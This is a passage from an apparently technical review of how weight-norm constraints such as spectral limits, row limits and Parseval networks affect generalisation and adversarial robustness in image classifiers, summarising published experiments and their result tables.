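| Data | No regularisation | Spectral limit | Batch normalisation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
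| CIFAR-10 | 88.39% | 88.98% | 90.45% | 93.25% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.14% | 57.51% | 64.17% | 70.19% |
| SVHN | 96.95% | 96.59% | 96.90% | 98.03% |
| MNIST | 99.25% | 99.34% | 99.27% | 99.50% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.49% | 91.64% | 91.30% | 92.36% |

By itself, the limit changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 1.4 points, but it added as much as 6 points when combined with batch normalisation. Gouk and colleagues also applied the limit to batch normalisation's own scaling factors, so the rescaling could not undo it. They found that batch normalisation left some layers with Lipschitz constants more than ten times as large as other training methods did, which would have left more for the limit to correct. This can't fully explain the larger gain, because their wide residual networks also used batch normalisation, and no version of the limit by itself changed the accuracy of those networks by more than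 0.8 points.

Gouk and colleagues trained fully connected ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 100 units on ten tabular data sets. These networks are the closest match to those in the theory. The spectral limit alone made no statistically significant difference on any of the data sets. The limit on absolute row sums alone helped significantly on two and hurt on two. Combined with batch normalisation, it had the highest average accuracy of all the methods on seven.

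Gouk and colleagues also tested Yoshida and Miyato's penalty, with much less success than its inventors. It lowered VGG19's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.1 points, and one residual network failed to train with it. Each group's own method did better in its own experiments, which is a reason to discount differences of about a point. Higher accuracy on clean images also doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy on attacked ones. Liang and Huang found that clean accuracy rose while robustness fell slightly.

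### Row limits with dropout

The best direct evidence for the L2,∞ constraint comes from work on dropout. Hinton and colleagues (2012) used the constraint instead of an L2 penalty in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, reasoning that a cap stops the weights from growing very large no matter how big the proposed update is.

Srivastava and colleagues later compared several regularisers on MNIST, using one ReLU network with hidden layers of 1,024, 1,024 and 2,048 units. They tuned the strength of each method on validation data.

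| Method | Test error |
|---|---|
| L2 penalty | 1.62% |
| Row limit | 1.35% |
| Dropout and L2 penalty | 1.25% |
| Dropout and row limit | 1.05% |

Networks trained with the row limit misclassified fewer of the 10,000 test digits than those trained with the L2 penalty, by 27 without dropout and by 20 with it. Either difference alone could be partly due to chance, but both favour the row limit. Srivastava and colleagues don't report training errors for these networks, but fully connected networks usually fit MNIST almost perfectly, as all of those in Farnia and colleagues' standard training did. So the row limit probably narrowed the generalisation gap by raising test accuracy.

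Their results for wider networks fit the theory less well. At a fixed row limit, the Rademacher bound for a network with two hidden layers doubles when its width doubles. With dropout and a row limit, however, the error of such a network was 1.01% with 4,096 units per layer and 0.95% with 8,192.

### Comparing thousands of networks

If norms explain generalisation, they should predict which of two trained networks has the smaller gap. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* by training 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. They varied seven training choices, including depth, width, dropout and weight decay, with three options for each. They stopped training when the loss reached 0.01 and discarded the few networks that never reached it. Almost all the rest fitted more than 99% of the training data, so differences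 in the gap were effectively differences in test error.

The table gives Kendall's τ for each measure, which is an average over all pairs of networks. A pair counts as +1 if the network with the larger measure also has the larger gap, and −1 if it has the smaller gap. The last three columns compare only networks that differ in one training choice.

| Measure | All pairs | Depth | Dropout | Weight decay |
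|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.537 | −0.908 | −0.762 | −0.073 |
| Distance from initialisation | −0.263 | 0.526 | −0.833 | −0.669 |
| Frobenius norm of all weights | 0.073 | 0.330 | −0.516 | 0.124 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.934 | 0.270 | 0.338 |
| Sharpness | 0.484 | 0.824 | 0.148 | 0.741 |

A τ of −0.537 means that the spectral bound ranked about 77% of pairs in the wrong order. Most of these errors come from differences in depth. The deeper networks in this study had smaller gaps, but the bound, which contains a product with one factor per layer, nearly always grew as layers were added. Dropout also narrowed the gap while increasing most of the norms, perhaps because a network needs larger weights to reach the same loss when half its units may be missing.

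The path norm did much better, ranking about 69% of pairs correctly. Sharpness, which measures how easily small changes to the weights raise the training loss, did better still.

These correlations don't show that capping a norm is useless. Jiang and colleagues compared networks whose norms differed as a side effect of other choices, whereas a norm constraint changes the norms on purpose. They also say that directly optimising some norms can improve generalisation. The weight-decay column comes closest to a deliberate change. There, the strength of the weight decay predicted the gap well but the spectral bound was almost unrelated to it, so the bound did not capture whatever effect weight decay had on these networks.

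An average such as τ can also hide consistent failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) instead examined how each of 24 measures performed in its worst conditions. Every measure always predicted the wrong direction of change in at least one set of conditions. Some measures were fairly reliable in 90% of conditions on SVHN, but none was reliable across both SVHN and CIFAR-10.

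### Can any uniform bound explain generalisation?

In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019), Nagarajan and Kolter found that the norms of trained networks grow with the size of the training set, fast enough that norm-based bounds get worse with more data even while test error falls. They also argued that a better choice of norm may not help, because the fault can lie in uniform convergence itself, the strategy of bounding the gap simultaneously for every function that training might return. Rademacher bounds use this strategy.

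A simplified version of their argument uses a linear classifier. Each input consists of a signal, equal to the label (+1 or −1) times $s$, and a noise vector of length $r$ with so many dimensions that any two noise vectors are almost perpendicular. The classifier's weights are the sum of the N training inputs, each multiplied by its label, which is what one gradient step from zero would give. Multiplying the label by the classifier's score then gives a margin of about

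- $Ns^2$ on a new example,
- $Ns^2 + r^2$ on a training example,
- $Ns^2 - r^2$ on a training example with its noise vector reversed.

If $Ns^2 = 1$ and $r^2 = 2$, these margins are 1, 3 and −1, so the classifier gets almost every new example right but every reversed training example wrong. Yet the reversed examples are as likely to be drawn as the originals, because the noise is equally likely to point either way.

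This makes a Rademacher bound vacuous. If we give each training example a random sign, reverse the noise in the examples marked plus, and train on the result, the new classifier misclassifies exactly the plus examples in the original set. About half the signs are plus, so the Rademacher complexity of the error rates is ½. The bound doubles that figure, so it can't guarantee an error below 100%, even though all these classifiers have a test error near zero.

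Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy replied in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (2020) that one can apply uniform convergence to a simpler stand-in for the trained classifier. In this example, deleting the noise part of the weights leaves a classifier that uses only the signal and is simple enough for uniform convergence to work. The proof must also show that the two classifiers agree on nearly all new examples, which is easy here but much harder for a deep network.

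A norm constraint partly addresses the problem of growing norms. Fixing c in advance caps the norms, so at a given margin the bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$. But if fitting more data at the same margin takes larger weights, a constrained network must have smaller margins or misclassify some examples, and either loosens the bound.

### Norms that depend on the optimiser

Norms don't always grow with the data, either. In *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* (Zhang and Louis, 2025), the path norm of a ResNet-50 changed differently with more data depending on the optimiser and its step size. Zhang and Louis trained the network on between 100 and 50,000 images of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. With stochastic gradient descent, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as they added data, faster than the test error did. With Adam at the same step size, it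 was near 0.1 and had no consistent trend. When they cut Adam's step size to a tenth, it started above 100,000 and fell by a factor of about 10,000 as the data grew. Test error barely differed between the three set-ups.

The path norm also kept changing after the network had fitted every training label, drifting down under gradient descent and up under Adam at the larger step size. When Zhang and Louis randomised a growing share of the labels, changing Adam's step size alone reversed the path norm's response. Spectral measures were also unstable across runs with nearly the same test error. The path norm's good performance in Jiang and colleagues' study may therefore depend on their training settings.

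Zhang and Louis accept that a measure should respond to the optimiser, since different optimisers can find different functions. They object only when the measure swings widely while predictions and test error stay almost the same. They had more success with a measure based on functions instead of weights, the probability that a network with random weights would fit the training data. A bound built on this probability ranked MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 correctly by difficulty and followed the fall in test error as the data grew. By design it ignores the optimiser, so it can't measure what a norm constraint adds during training. Zhang and Louis note that enforcing a Lipschitz limit often improves accuracy on new data, even though they distrust norms as predictors of it.

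## Does a norm constraint alone raise accuracy under attack?

Limiting the weight norms of an ordinary ReLU network without adversarial training improves accuracy modestly under weak attacks and very little under strong ones. In the most careful test, convolutional classifiers trained with several norm penalties classified almost no images correctly when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 4 levels out of 255. Networks redesigned around the constraint, such as Qian and Wegman's nonexpansive network, do somewhat better.

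### Yu and Gao's noise test

Yu and Gao tested robustness with random noise and ran no attack. They trained six fully connected networks, each with two hidden layers of 784 units, on clean MNIST digits, and then added Gaussian noise to every pixel of the test images. The last three columns give accuracy at three of their five noise levels, labelled by standard deviation.

| Regularisation | No noise | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
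|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.88% | 96.09% | 93.57% | 85.35% |
| L1 penalty | 97.64% | 97.19% | 95.97% | 86.67% |
| Row limit, c = 0.2 | 96.89% | 96.61% | 94.37% | 87.02% |
| Row limit, c = 0.3 | 97.50% | 97.03% | 95.25% | 86.22% |
| Row limit, c = 0.4 | 97.91% | 97.61% | 95.66% | 85.87% |
| Row limit, c = 0.5 | 97.79% | 97.49% | 94.29% | 85.62% |

At the highest noise level, accuracy rises steadily as c falls, and this trend is less likely to be due to chance than a single difference would be. But the largest gain is only 1.67 points, and the L1 penalty gains 1.32. Yu and Gao chose the smallest of four candidate strengths for the penalty, so a weaker penalty might have done even better.

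Random noise is a poor substitute for an attack because hardly any of it points in a harmful direction. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 on each of 784 pixels has a norm of about 0.5 × 28 = 14, larger than that of a typical MNIST image, but it moves the image by only about 0.5 along any one direction. If every image lay 0.53 from a flat decision boundary, the noise would push about 15% of them across it, giving an accuracy of 85%, but an attacker could get every image misclassified with a change of norm 0.53. In this simple model, raising accuracy under noise from 85.35% to 87.02% corresponds to increasing the distance to the boundary from 0.53 to 0.56.

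The noise test is sure to rank networks in the right order only if their boundaries are flat, and they needn't be. For example, a network might give the wrong label in a slice of input space 0.01 wide, at a distance of 0.1 from an image. The same noise would land in the slice less than 1% of the time, but an attacker could reach it with a change of only about 0.1.

### Parseval networks under a one-step attack

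Cisse and colleagues tested their Parseval networks, whose weight matrices have nearly perpendicular rows, with the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step from the original image:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x \text{loss}).$$

Their main experiments used wide residual networks. The baseline had weight decay, batch normalisation and dropout. One version constrained only the weight matrices, and the full version also replaced each residual sum with a weighted average. All the networks in the table trained on clean images. The column headings give the length of the perturbation as a fraction of the image's length.

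| Data | Network | Clean | 1/316 | 1/178 | 1/100 | 1/45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Baseline | 95.63% | 90.16% | 85.97% | 76.62% | 67.21% |
| | Orthogonal weights only | 95.82% | 91.85% | 88.56% | 78.79% | 61.38% |
| | Full Parseval | 96.28% | 93.03% | 90.40% | 81.76% | 69.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | Baseline | 79.70% | 65.76% | 57.27% | 44.62% | 34.49% |
| | Orthogonal weights only | 81.07% | 70.33% | 63.78% | 49.97% | 32.99% |
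| | Full Parseval | 80.72% | 72.43% | 66.41% | 55.41% | 41.19% |
| SVHN | Baseline | 98.38% | 97.04% | 95.18% | 92.71% | 88.11% |
| | Orthogonal weights only | 97.91% | 97.55% | 96.35% | 93.73% | 89.09% |
| | Full Parseval | 98.13% | 97.86% | 96.19% | 93.55% | 88.47% |

The full method beat the baseline under attack in every column, by up to 11 points on CIFAR-100 but by about a point or less on SVHN. The weight constraint alone was less reliable, and did worse than the baseline on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 under the largest perturbation.

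A possible reason is that residual connections can raise the Lipschitz bound. If a residual block computes $x + g(x)$ and $g$ has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the sum can have a constant of 2. The CIFAR networks have 12 such blocks, so the bound could reach $2^{12}$, or 4,096, even with perfectly orthogonal weights. A weighted average of $x$ and $g(x)$ keeps the constant at 1. Even the full method may not achieve this in practice, because Cisse and colleagues did not take batch normalisation into account. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) points out this omission and gives it as the reason Parseval networks are less robust than Qian and Wegman's.

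Cisse and colleagues also trained fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 2,048 units, which are closer to Yu and Gao's networks. The Parseval versions were consistently more accurate under attack than those with weight decay on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and they did as well as an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10.

Among the residual networks, the full Parseval network was more accurate than an adversarially trained baseline at the two smallest perturbations on both CIFAR sets, but less accurate at the two largest. At the largest, it scored 69.10% on CIFAR-10, compared with 84.87% for the baseline. Combining the two methods changed accuracy little on CIFAR-10, while on CIFAR-100 it raised accuracy by 6 points at the smallest perturbation and lowered it by 12 at the largest. However, the adversarial training used one-step examples, and a network can learn to resist those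 without resisting multi-step attacks.

### How small score differences can make an attack fail

A one-step attack can fail because the loss surface curves between the original image and the end of the step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) reduces this problem by taking many small steps, recomputing the gradient each time and moving the image back whenever it leaves the allowed radius. Constrained networks pose another problem for both attacks because their scores tend to be close together.

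Write $z_j$ for the score of class $j$, $p_j$ for the probability that the network assigns to it, and $y$ for the correct class. The gradient of the logarithmic loss is

$$\nabla_x \text{loss} = \sum_{j \neq y} p_j\,(\nabla z_j - \nabla z_y).$$

Each term pushes the image towards one rival class, weighted by that rival's probability. When the scores are far apart, the strongest rival gets most of the weight. When they are close together, all ten probabilities are near 0.1, so the attack pushes towards all nine rivals with nearly equal weight.

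Suppose the nine directions are perpendicular, with equal slopes, and the nearest rival is a distance $d$ away. Nine perpendicular unit vectors add up to a vector of length 3, so a step of length $t$ along their sum moves the image only $t/3$ towards each rival. The attack therefore needs a perturbation of length $3d$, although one of length $d$ would be enough. Taking more steps doesn't help as long as the scores stay close together. A tester would conclude that the network is three times as robust as it is. Multiplying the scores by a large constant before the attack would expose the error, since this changes no labels.

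Some attacks also take steps proportional to the gradient. Once the scores are close together, halving them halves the step, so the attack may hardly move the image. The fast gradient sign method avoids this problem because it uses only the sign of each gradient component.

Very large scores cause the opposite error. If the margin is above about 100, the other classes' probabilities are too small for single-precision arithmetic to represent, so the computed gradient is zero and the attack stays at its starting point. This would make an unconstrained network look more robust than it is, so a weak attack can bias the comparison in either direction.

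AutoAttack (Croce and Hein, 2020) avoids most of these problems by combining four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically, one searches for the nearest point on the decision boundary, and one uses random search without gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. The loss in one of the PGD versions is a ratio of score differences, so multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change the loss.

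### A longer attack changes the ranking

Experiments with a different norm penalty show how much the attack matters. Liu, Cui and Chan (2020), in *Improve Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks*, start from the fact that training can lower a ReLU network's weight-decay penalty just by shifting scale between layers. Once it has done so, the penalty for a network with L weight layers is

$$L\left(\prod_{l=1}^{L}\|W_l\|_F\right)^{2/L}.$$

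Doubling one matrix then multiplies the penalty by $4^{1/L}$, an increase of 59% for three layers but only 9% for sixteen. Liu and his co-authors therefore penalise the product of the squared norms directly, or its logarithm in deep networks. They add a term that favours matrices with many weights near zero. Multiplying one matrix by a positive constant and dividing another by the same constant changes neither term.

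Their claim that weight decay is ineffective seems too strong, because the penalty above still rises with the product. The two methods differ in how steeply they penalise the product. Any benefit may also come partly from the second term, which doesn't limit size.

On MNIST, the penalty worked slightly better than weight decay for a fully connected network with two hidden layers. Accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.03 rose from 87.68% to 90.09%, and clean accuracy rose from 96.98% to 97.66%.

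The results for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 were much less consistent. The table again covers training on clean images, and "averaged" means weighted averages replace the residual sums.

| Method | Clean | One step, 0.01 | Ten steps, 0.01 | One step, 0.03 | Ten steps, 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 92.22% | 47.18% | 21.25% | 20.04% | 2.03% |
| Orthogonal weights only | 92.86% | 45.25% | 12.78% | 21.60% | 0.55% |
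| Full Parseval | 91.33% | 42.73% | 27.90% | 14.19% | 1.01% |
| Product penalty | 92.45% | 50.34% | 16.71% | 28.50% | 3.03% |
| Product penalty, averaged | 89.06% | 53.17% | 30.87% | 28.89% | 12.40% |

With a radius of 0.01, the product penalty beat weight decay by 3 points under the one-step attack but lost to it by more than 4 points under the ten-step attack. The full Parseval network rose from last place under the one-step attack to second under the ten-step attack. One-step results, including those in Cisse and colleagues' table, are therefore a poor basis for ranking these methods.

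Only the averaged version of the product penalty beat weight decay in every column showing accuracy under attack, but it lowered clean accuracy by 3 points. It still scored only 12.40% under the ten-step attack at radius 0.03. Ten steps is a short attack, since in Qian and Wegman's comparison an adversarially trained network was still losing accuracy long after 100 steps.

### Norm penalties under AutoAttack

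In a stricter test, Liang and Huang (2021, *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*) trained four convolutional architectures on clean CIFAR-10 images. They used weight decay, singular-value clipping or their own method, norm decay, and then attacked the networks with AutoAttack.

Norm decay penalises either the largest row sum or the largest column sum of absolute weights in a layer's full matrix. Both are easy to compute for a convolution, whereas the spectral norm needs power iteration. The largest row sum, for example, is the largest sum of absolute weights in any single filter. Liang and Huang measured speed-ups of up to 14,000 times over methods for computing spectral norms.

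At attack radii of 8/255 and 4/255 per pixel value, almost every network had a robust accuracy of zero, so the experiments used a smaller radius of 1/255. The table gives robust accuracy without a penalty, at the strongest setting of each method, and at the best of all 16 settings.

| Network | None | Weight decay | Clipping at 0.5 | Column-sum decay | Row-sum decay | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
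| VGG | 60.2% | 56.3% | 48.8% | 56.5% | 56.9% | 62.5% |
| ResNet | 37.0% | 28.2% | 35.2% | 24.5% | 20.0% | 43.2% |
| SENet | 35.7% | 23.5% | 30.5% | 33.6% | 28.6% | 38.2% |
| RegNet | 34.8% | 23.7% | 27.7% | 29.2% | 23.2% | 34.3% |

The strongest setting lowered robust accuracy in all 16 cases, by between 2 and 17 points. Clean accuracy often rose. Weight decay of 0.001 raised RegNet's clean accuracy from 91.8% to 94.4% but lowered its robust accuracy from 34.8% to 30.3%.

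Weaker penalties had mixed effects. Of all 64 combinations of network and setting, 22 had higher robust accuracy than the same network without a penalty. The largest gain came from clipping, the method closest to a spectral-norm constraint. With singular values clipped at 1.5, ResNet's robust accuracy rose from 37.0% to 43.2% and its clean accuracy rose by a percentage point. But clipping lowered VGG's robust accuracy at every setting, so it isn't a dependable defence.

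Batch normalisation makes the results harder to interpret because its rescaling may have undone much of the effect of shrinking the weights, leaving the penalised networks almost as steep as the others. The standard versions of ResNet, SENet and RegNet apply it after their convolutions, and the penalties covered only convolutional and fully connected layers.

Liang and Huang suggest a different explanation. A network is robust if its output changes slowly near the data, even if it changes quickly elsewhere. They think a penalty on the weights leaves fewer ways to achieve this, and that training reduces local smoothness somewhat to maintain accuracy on clean data. They did not measure local steepness, so their explanation remains a guess.

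They also attacked a network that Li and colleagues published in 2019, which combines orthogonal convolutions with GroupSort. Its clean accuracy was 72.2%, but its robust accuracy at radius 8/255 was only 8.4%, compared with about 59.5% for the best adversarially trained networks of the time. This is a harsh test for a network with a spectral constraint, which limits the effect of changes measured by Euclidean length. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 moves an image a Euclidean distance of 1.74, about 12 times the radius of 0.14 at which researchers often certify such networks. Still, the orthogonal network gives little protection against changes of this size.

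### Large norms don't imply a fragile network

Liang and Huang support their experiments with two propositions. The first is that a ReLU network can have arbitrarily large norms in every layer and still have a Lipschitz constant of zero. A chain of single units proves this. The first unit computes $h = \max(0, Mx)$ and the second computes $\max(0, -Mh)$. Since $h$ is never negative, the second unit always outputs zero, however large $M$ is. Multiplying that zero by another $M$ still gives zero, so the network computes a constant function.

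A constant function is useless as a classifier, but this chain can also be placed alongside any robust network, layer by layer, with its output added to one of the scores. Every weight matrix then has a norm of at least M, and the network's function is unchanged.

The second proposition states that a network can have perfect robust accuracy and an arbitrarily large Lipschitz constant, provided that inputs from different classes are always more than 2ε apart. For example, take one input at 0 with label 1, another at 3 with label 2, and an attack radius of 1. The function

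$$f(x) = 1 + \max(0,\; s(x - 1.5)) - \max(0,\; s(x-1.5) - 1)$$

is 1 up to x = 1.5 and then climbs to 2 with slope $s$. If $s$ is at least 2, it finishes climbing by x = 2. An attacker can reach only the intervals from −1 to 1 and from 2 to 4, where the function is flat and correct. The slope in the gap between them can be as large as we like.

Both propositions are correct, and they refute the idea that large norms indicate fragility. But they show only that robustness doesn't require small norms. A network with a small Lipschitz constant and a large margin is still provably robust, and neither proposition establishes whether training under a norm limit tends to produce such a network.

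Liang and Huang also argue that a Lipschitz limit reduces accuracy, because no function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can closely fit 1/x between 0.5 and 1, where the slope of 1/x reaches 4 in magnitude. This is a fair objection for regression, but it doesn't directly apply to classification, because scaling down all of a classifier's scores by the same factor doesn't change its labels.

In their last experiment, they trained the same four architectures with three kinds of adversarial training and found that the layer norms were similar to or larger than those of ordinarily trained networks. The increase was greatest in ResNet and SENet. Adversarial training evidently doesn't work by shrinking the weights. However, the comparison leaves out the margins, and a network with twice the norm and three times the margin would have a better guarantee. Batch normalisation again makes the raw norms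 hard to interpret.

### Single-frequency attacks

A spectral constraint has a more direct effect on attacks that add a single wave pattern to an image. Tsuzuku and Sato proposed such an attack, the single Fourier attack, in 2019. It needs no access to the network's weights, and one pattern can fool a network on many images.

The attack works because a convolution, if the image wraps around at its edges, changes only the height and position of a wave, not its frequency. The inputs it amplifies most are therefore waves, and with one input and one output channel, the layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it amplifies any wave. Stacking convolutions preserves this structure. ReLUs disturb it, but the attack still succeeds on many common architectures. Clipping a layer's singular values limits how much it amplifies waves of every frequency.

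In *Absum*, Kanai, Ida and colleagues (2019) confirmed that the constraint helps. On five image datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, it protected networks against the single Fourier attack better than L1 or L2 penalties did. It also made them more robust to attacks computed on other networks.

Because the constraint takes a lot of computation, Kanai and colleagues proposed a substitute called Absum, which penalises the absolute value of the *sum* of each filter's weights. They report similar protection in about a tenth of the time. They argue that a layer's inputs are never negative after a ReLU, so the usual worst case, an input with mixed signs, can't occur. However, a perturbation can still have mixed signs, because it can raise some values and lower others. The filter (1, −1) has a sum of zero, so Absum doesn't penalise it, but the filter doubles the height of a wave that alternates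 between +1 and −1. Absum therefore doesn't guarantee a small spectral norm.

These gains are against attackers who can't compute the network's own gradients. Against PGD, Kanai and colleagues claim an improvement only when they combine Absum with adversarial training.

### Matching clean accuracy at a lower Lipschitz bound

Newhouse and colleagues compared two small ReLU networks with the same clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, about 45%. The network they trained with Muon and their soft cap on the singular values had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2, while the one they trained with AdamW and weight decay had a bound of 7,618.8.

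These bounds use root-mean-square lengths, which divide a vector's Euclidean length by the square root of its number of entries. The network has 3,072 inputs and 10 outputs, so multiplying by √(10/3072) converts the bounds to the Euclidean ones used elsewhere, giving about 0.87 and 435. A margin of 1 would guarantee a radius of 0.81 for the constrained network but only 0.0016 for the other.

Newhouse and colleagues attacked both networks on 2,000 test images with perturbations of limited Euclidean length. The constrained network's accuracy fell more gradually, and fooling it required larger perturbations. Its average confidence in the correct class started lower but also fell more slowly.

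This is encouraging because equal clean accuracy rules out one common explanation for a difference in robustness. But the comparison covers only one pair of networks, which differ in optimiser and step size as well as in the constraint. The lower confidence also implies that the constrained network's scores were closer together, and an attack on the logarithmic loss can miss adversarial examples in that case. Testing both networks with an attack such as AutoAttack would show how much of the difference is real.

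### The directions of the rows

A norm constraint limits the length of each row of a weight matrix, or how much the rows together can stretch an input. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) describes a vulnerability that comes from the directions of the rows.

In this setup, K clusters make up two classes, much as zeros, twos, fours, sixes and eights make up the even digits. The cluster centres $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_K$ are perpendicular unit vectors, and the data lie close to them. The first $K_1$ clusters form the positive class and the other $K_2$ the negative class.

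One ReLU network that separates the classes needs only two hidden units. One unit's row points along the average of the positive centres and the other's along the average of the negative ones:

$$F(x) = \max\left(0,\; \sum_{k \le K_1} \mu_k \cdot x\right) - \max\left(0,\; \sum_{k > K_1} \mu_k \cdot x\right).$$

At any positive centre, F equals 1. An attacker can lower the image's component along every positive centre and raise it along every negative one, all by the same small amount. A perturbation of total length $t$ changes each of the K components by $t/\sqrt K$ and so lowers F by $t\sqrt K$. The label therefore flips at a radius of $1/\sqrt K$, which is 0.32 for ten clusters and 0.1 for a hundred.

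A much more robust classifier exists. Centres in different classes are √2 apart, so no classifier can protect all of them beyond a radius of √2/2, or about 0.71. Min and Vidal show that a network can nearly reach this radius for any number of clusters if it has a separate row for each centre and raises each unit's output to a power p of at least 2. The power suppresses the many small changes that add up in F. Separate rows help less with plain ReLUs and no biases, because an attacker can still combine small changes to all the units of the opposing class. The radius is then $1/\sqrt{1+K_2}$ at a positive centre, or 0.41 with five clusters in each class. Frei and colleagues showed in 2023 that suitable biases can fix this, but gradient training doesn't find that solution.

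Min and Vidal conjecture that a ReLU network trained from very small initial weights ends up close to F. Early in training, while the rows are still short, each row turns towards a sum of the training inputs that activate its unit. For a plain ReLU, every such input counts equally, so the row ends up pointing at the class average. If the ReLU is raised to a power of 3 or more, inputs already close to the row's direction count for more, and the row moves towards a single cluster. *Feature Averaging* (2024) later proved the conjecture in a slightly different setting where the output weights are fixed.

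Neither norm constraint steers training away from the fragile solution, F. Both F and the ReLU network with one row per cluster and no biases need a product of spectral norms of √K to give every centre a score of 1 or −1, so a spectral limit does not favour either one. A row limit favours F. With h hidden units shared equally among the directions and five clusters in each class, F can reach a margin √5 times as large as the other network's under the same c, because more of its units respond to each input. Since the usual loss is lower for larger margins, a tight row limit could make training more likely to reach the fragile solution.

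Min and Vidal tested their idea on synthetic data with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions. The rows of the trained ReLU network pointed at the two class averages. The network with p = 3 had rows that pointed at individual clusters, and it was much more robust under a PGD attack. They then trained networks with 500 hidden units to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones. Accuracy under a strong PGD attack from AutoAttack rose with p, and clean accuracy rose slightly too. Real digits do not form perpendicular clusters, and the rows did not learn individual digits, but the hidden units' responses were more varied than in the ReLU network.

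Cisse and colleagues saw something similar in their fully connected CIFAR-10 networks. In the second layer of an ordinary network, 1.5% of the dimensions accounted for 99% of the variation in the units' responses. In a Parseval network the figure was 82.6%, so keeping the weight matrix's rows perpendicular did stop the units from all responding to the same few features. But the adversarially trained network also used only 1.5% of its dimensions, so varied responses aren't essential to robustness.

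## Does a norm constraint help when added to adversarial training?

A norm constraint probably helps, though stopping training early may provide much of the same benefit. Farnia and colleagues added a spectral-norm limit to adversarial training in 32 settings. Accuracy under attack rose in 27 and stayed the same in five. On CIFAR-10, the gains against a 15-step attack were between 5 and 13 percentage points. But they compared networks at the end of training, and adversarially trained networks tend to lose robustness in the later stages. Stopping sooner avoids much of that loss without constraining any weights, and these experiments don't show how much a spectral-norm limit would add to early stopping.

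### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training leaves an unusually large generalisation gap. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) cites a ResNet that reached about 96% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 training images but only 47% on test images.

Longer adversarial training can also widen the gap by increasing test error. In ordinary training, more passes through the data usually do no harm to test accuracy, even after the network has fitted every label. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained networks on CIFAR-10 against an attack that could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. Error on attacked test images reached its lowest point, 43.2%, shortly after the first cut in the optimiser's step size. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while error on attacked training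 images kept falling. Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting.

They found it on four image sets and under two kinds of attack. An ℓ∞ attack limits the change to each pixel value, and an ℓ2 attack limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. The table gives error under attack.

| Data | Attack | Lowest test error | Final test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞ | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| SVHN | ℓ2 | 25.2% | 26.4% |
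| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞ | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2 | 56.8% | 62.5% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 62.7% | 85.5% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 | 63.0% | 94.8% |

Early stopping is a simple remedy. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images, measured the error on attacked versions of them during training, and kept the network from the point where that error was lowest. For an 18-layer ResNet this gave 46.9% error, compared with 46.7% when the stopping point was chosen using the test set. Early stopping also made plain adversarial training as good as TRADES, a newer method whose reported error of 43.4% had looked like a substantial advance. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end of training, its error rose to 50.6%.

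They then tried other remedies on the same ResNet, tuning the strength of each.

| Method | Lowest test error | Final test error |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| L1 penalty | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| L2 penalty | 46.4% | 55.2% |
| Cutout (masking part of each image) | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup (blending pairs of images) | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| Extra images with machine-made labels | 40.2% | 47.1% |

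The two penalties are the closest here to a norm constraint, and they did worst. A penalty strong enough to prevent robust overfitting also kept the network from fitting the data properly. Adding the L2 penalty to early stopping gained about 0.3 points. Only the extra images brought a clear improvement, and data has remained the main source of progress. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, say that robust accuracy has stagnated except for advances that rely on extreme amounts of synthetic data.

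Rice and colleagues didn't test a spectral limit, so their results don't rule out that one could help. But those results do mean that any method tested without early stopping is compared against a weak baseline.

Rice and colleagues found that wider networks had lower error under attack, even though robust overfitting occurred at every width. In a theoretical paper, *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, Shi, Liu and Cao (2024) construct large networks that fit attacked training data almost perfectly and still resist attacks on new data, provided that the classes are well separated and the attack radius isn't too large. The size required depends on how smooth the target function is. They also conclude that some robust gap is inevitable.

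### What an attack adds to Rademacher complexity

Yin and colleagues asked how Rademacher complexity changes when an attacker may perturb every input. For a linear classifier with weights $w$ and labels $y = \pm 1$, the worst ℓ∞ attack is easy to find. The attacker moves each of the $d$ input values by ε against the sign of its weight, which gives

$$\min_{\|r\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} y\,w\cdot(x+r) \;=\; y\,w\cdot x \;-\; \varepsilon\|w\|_1.$$

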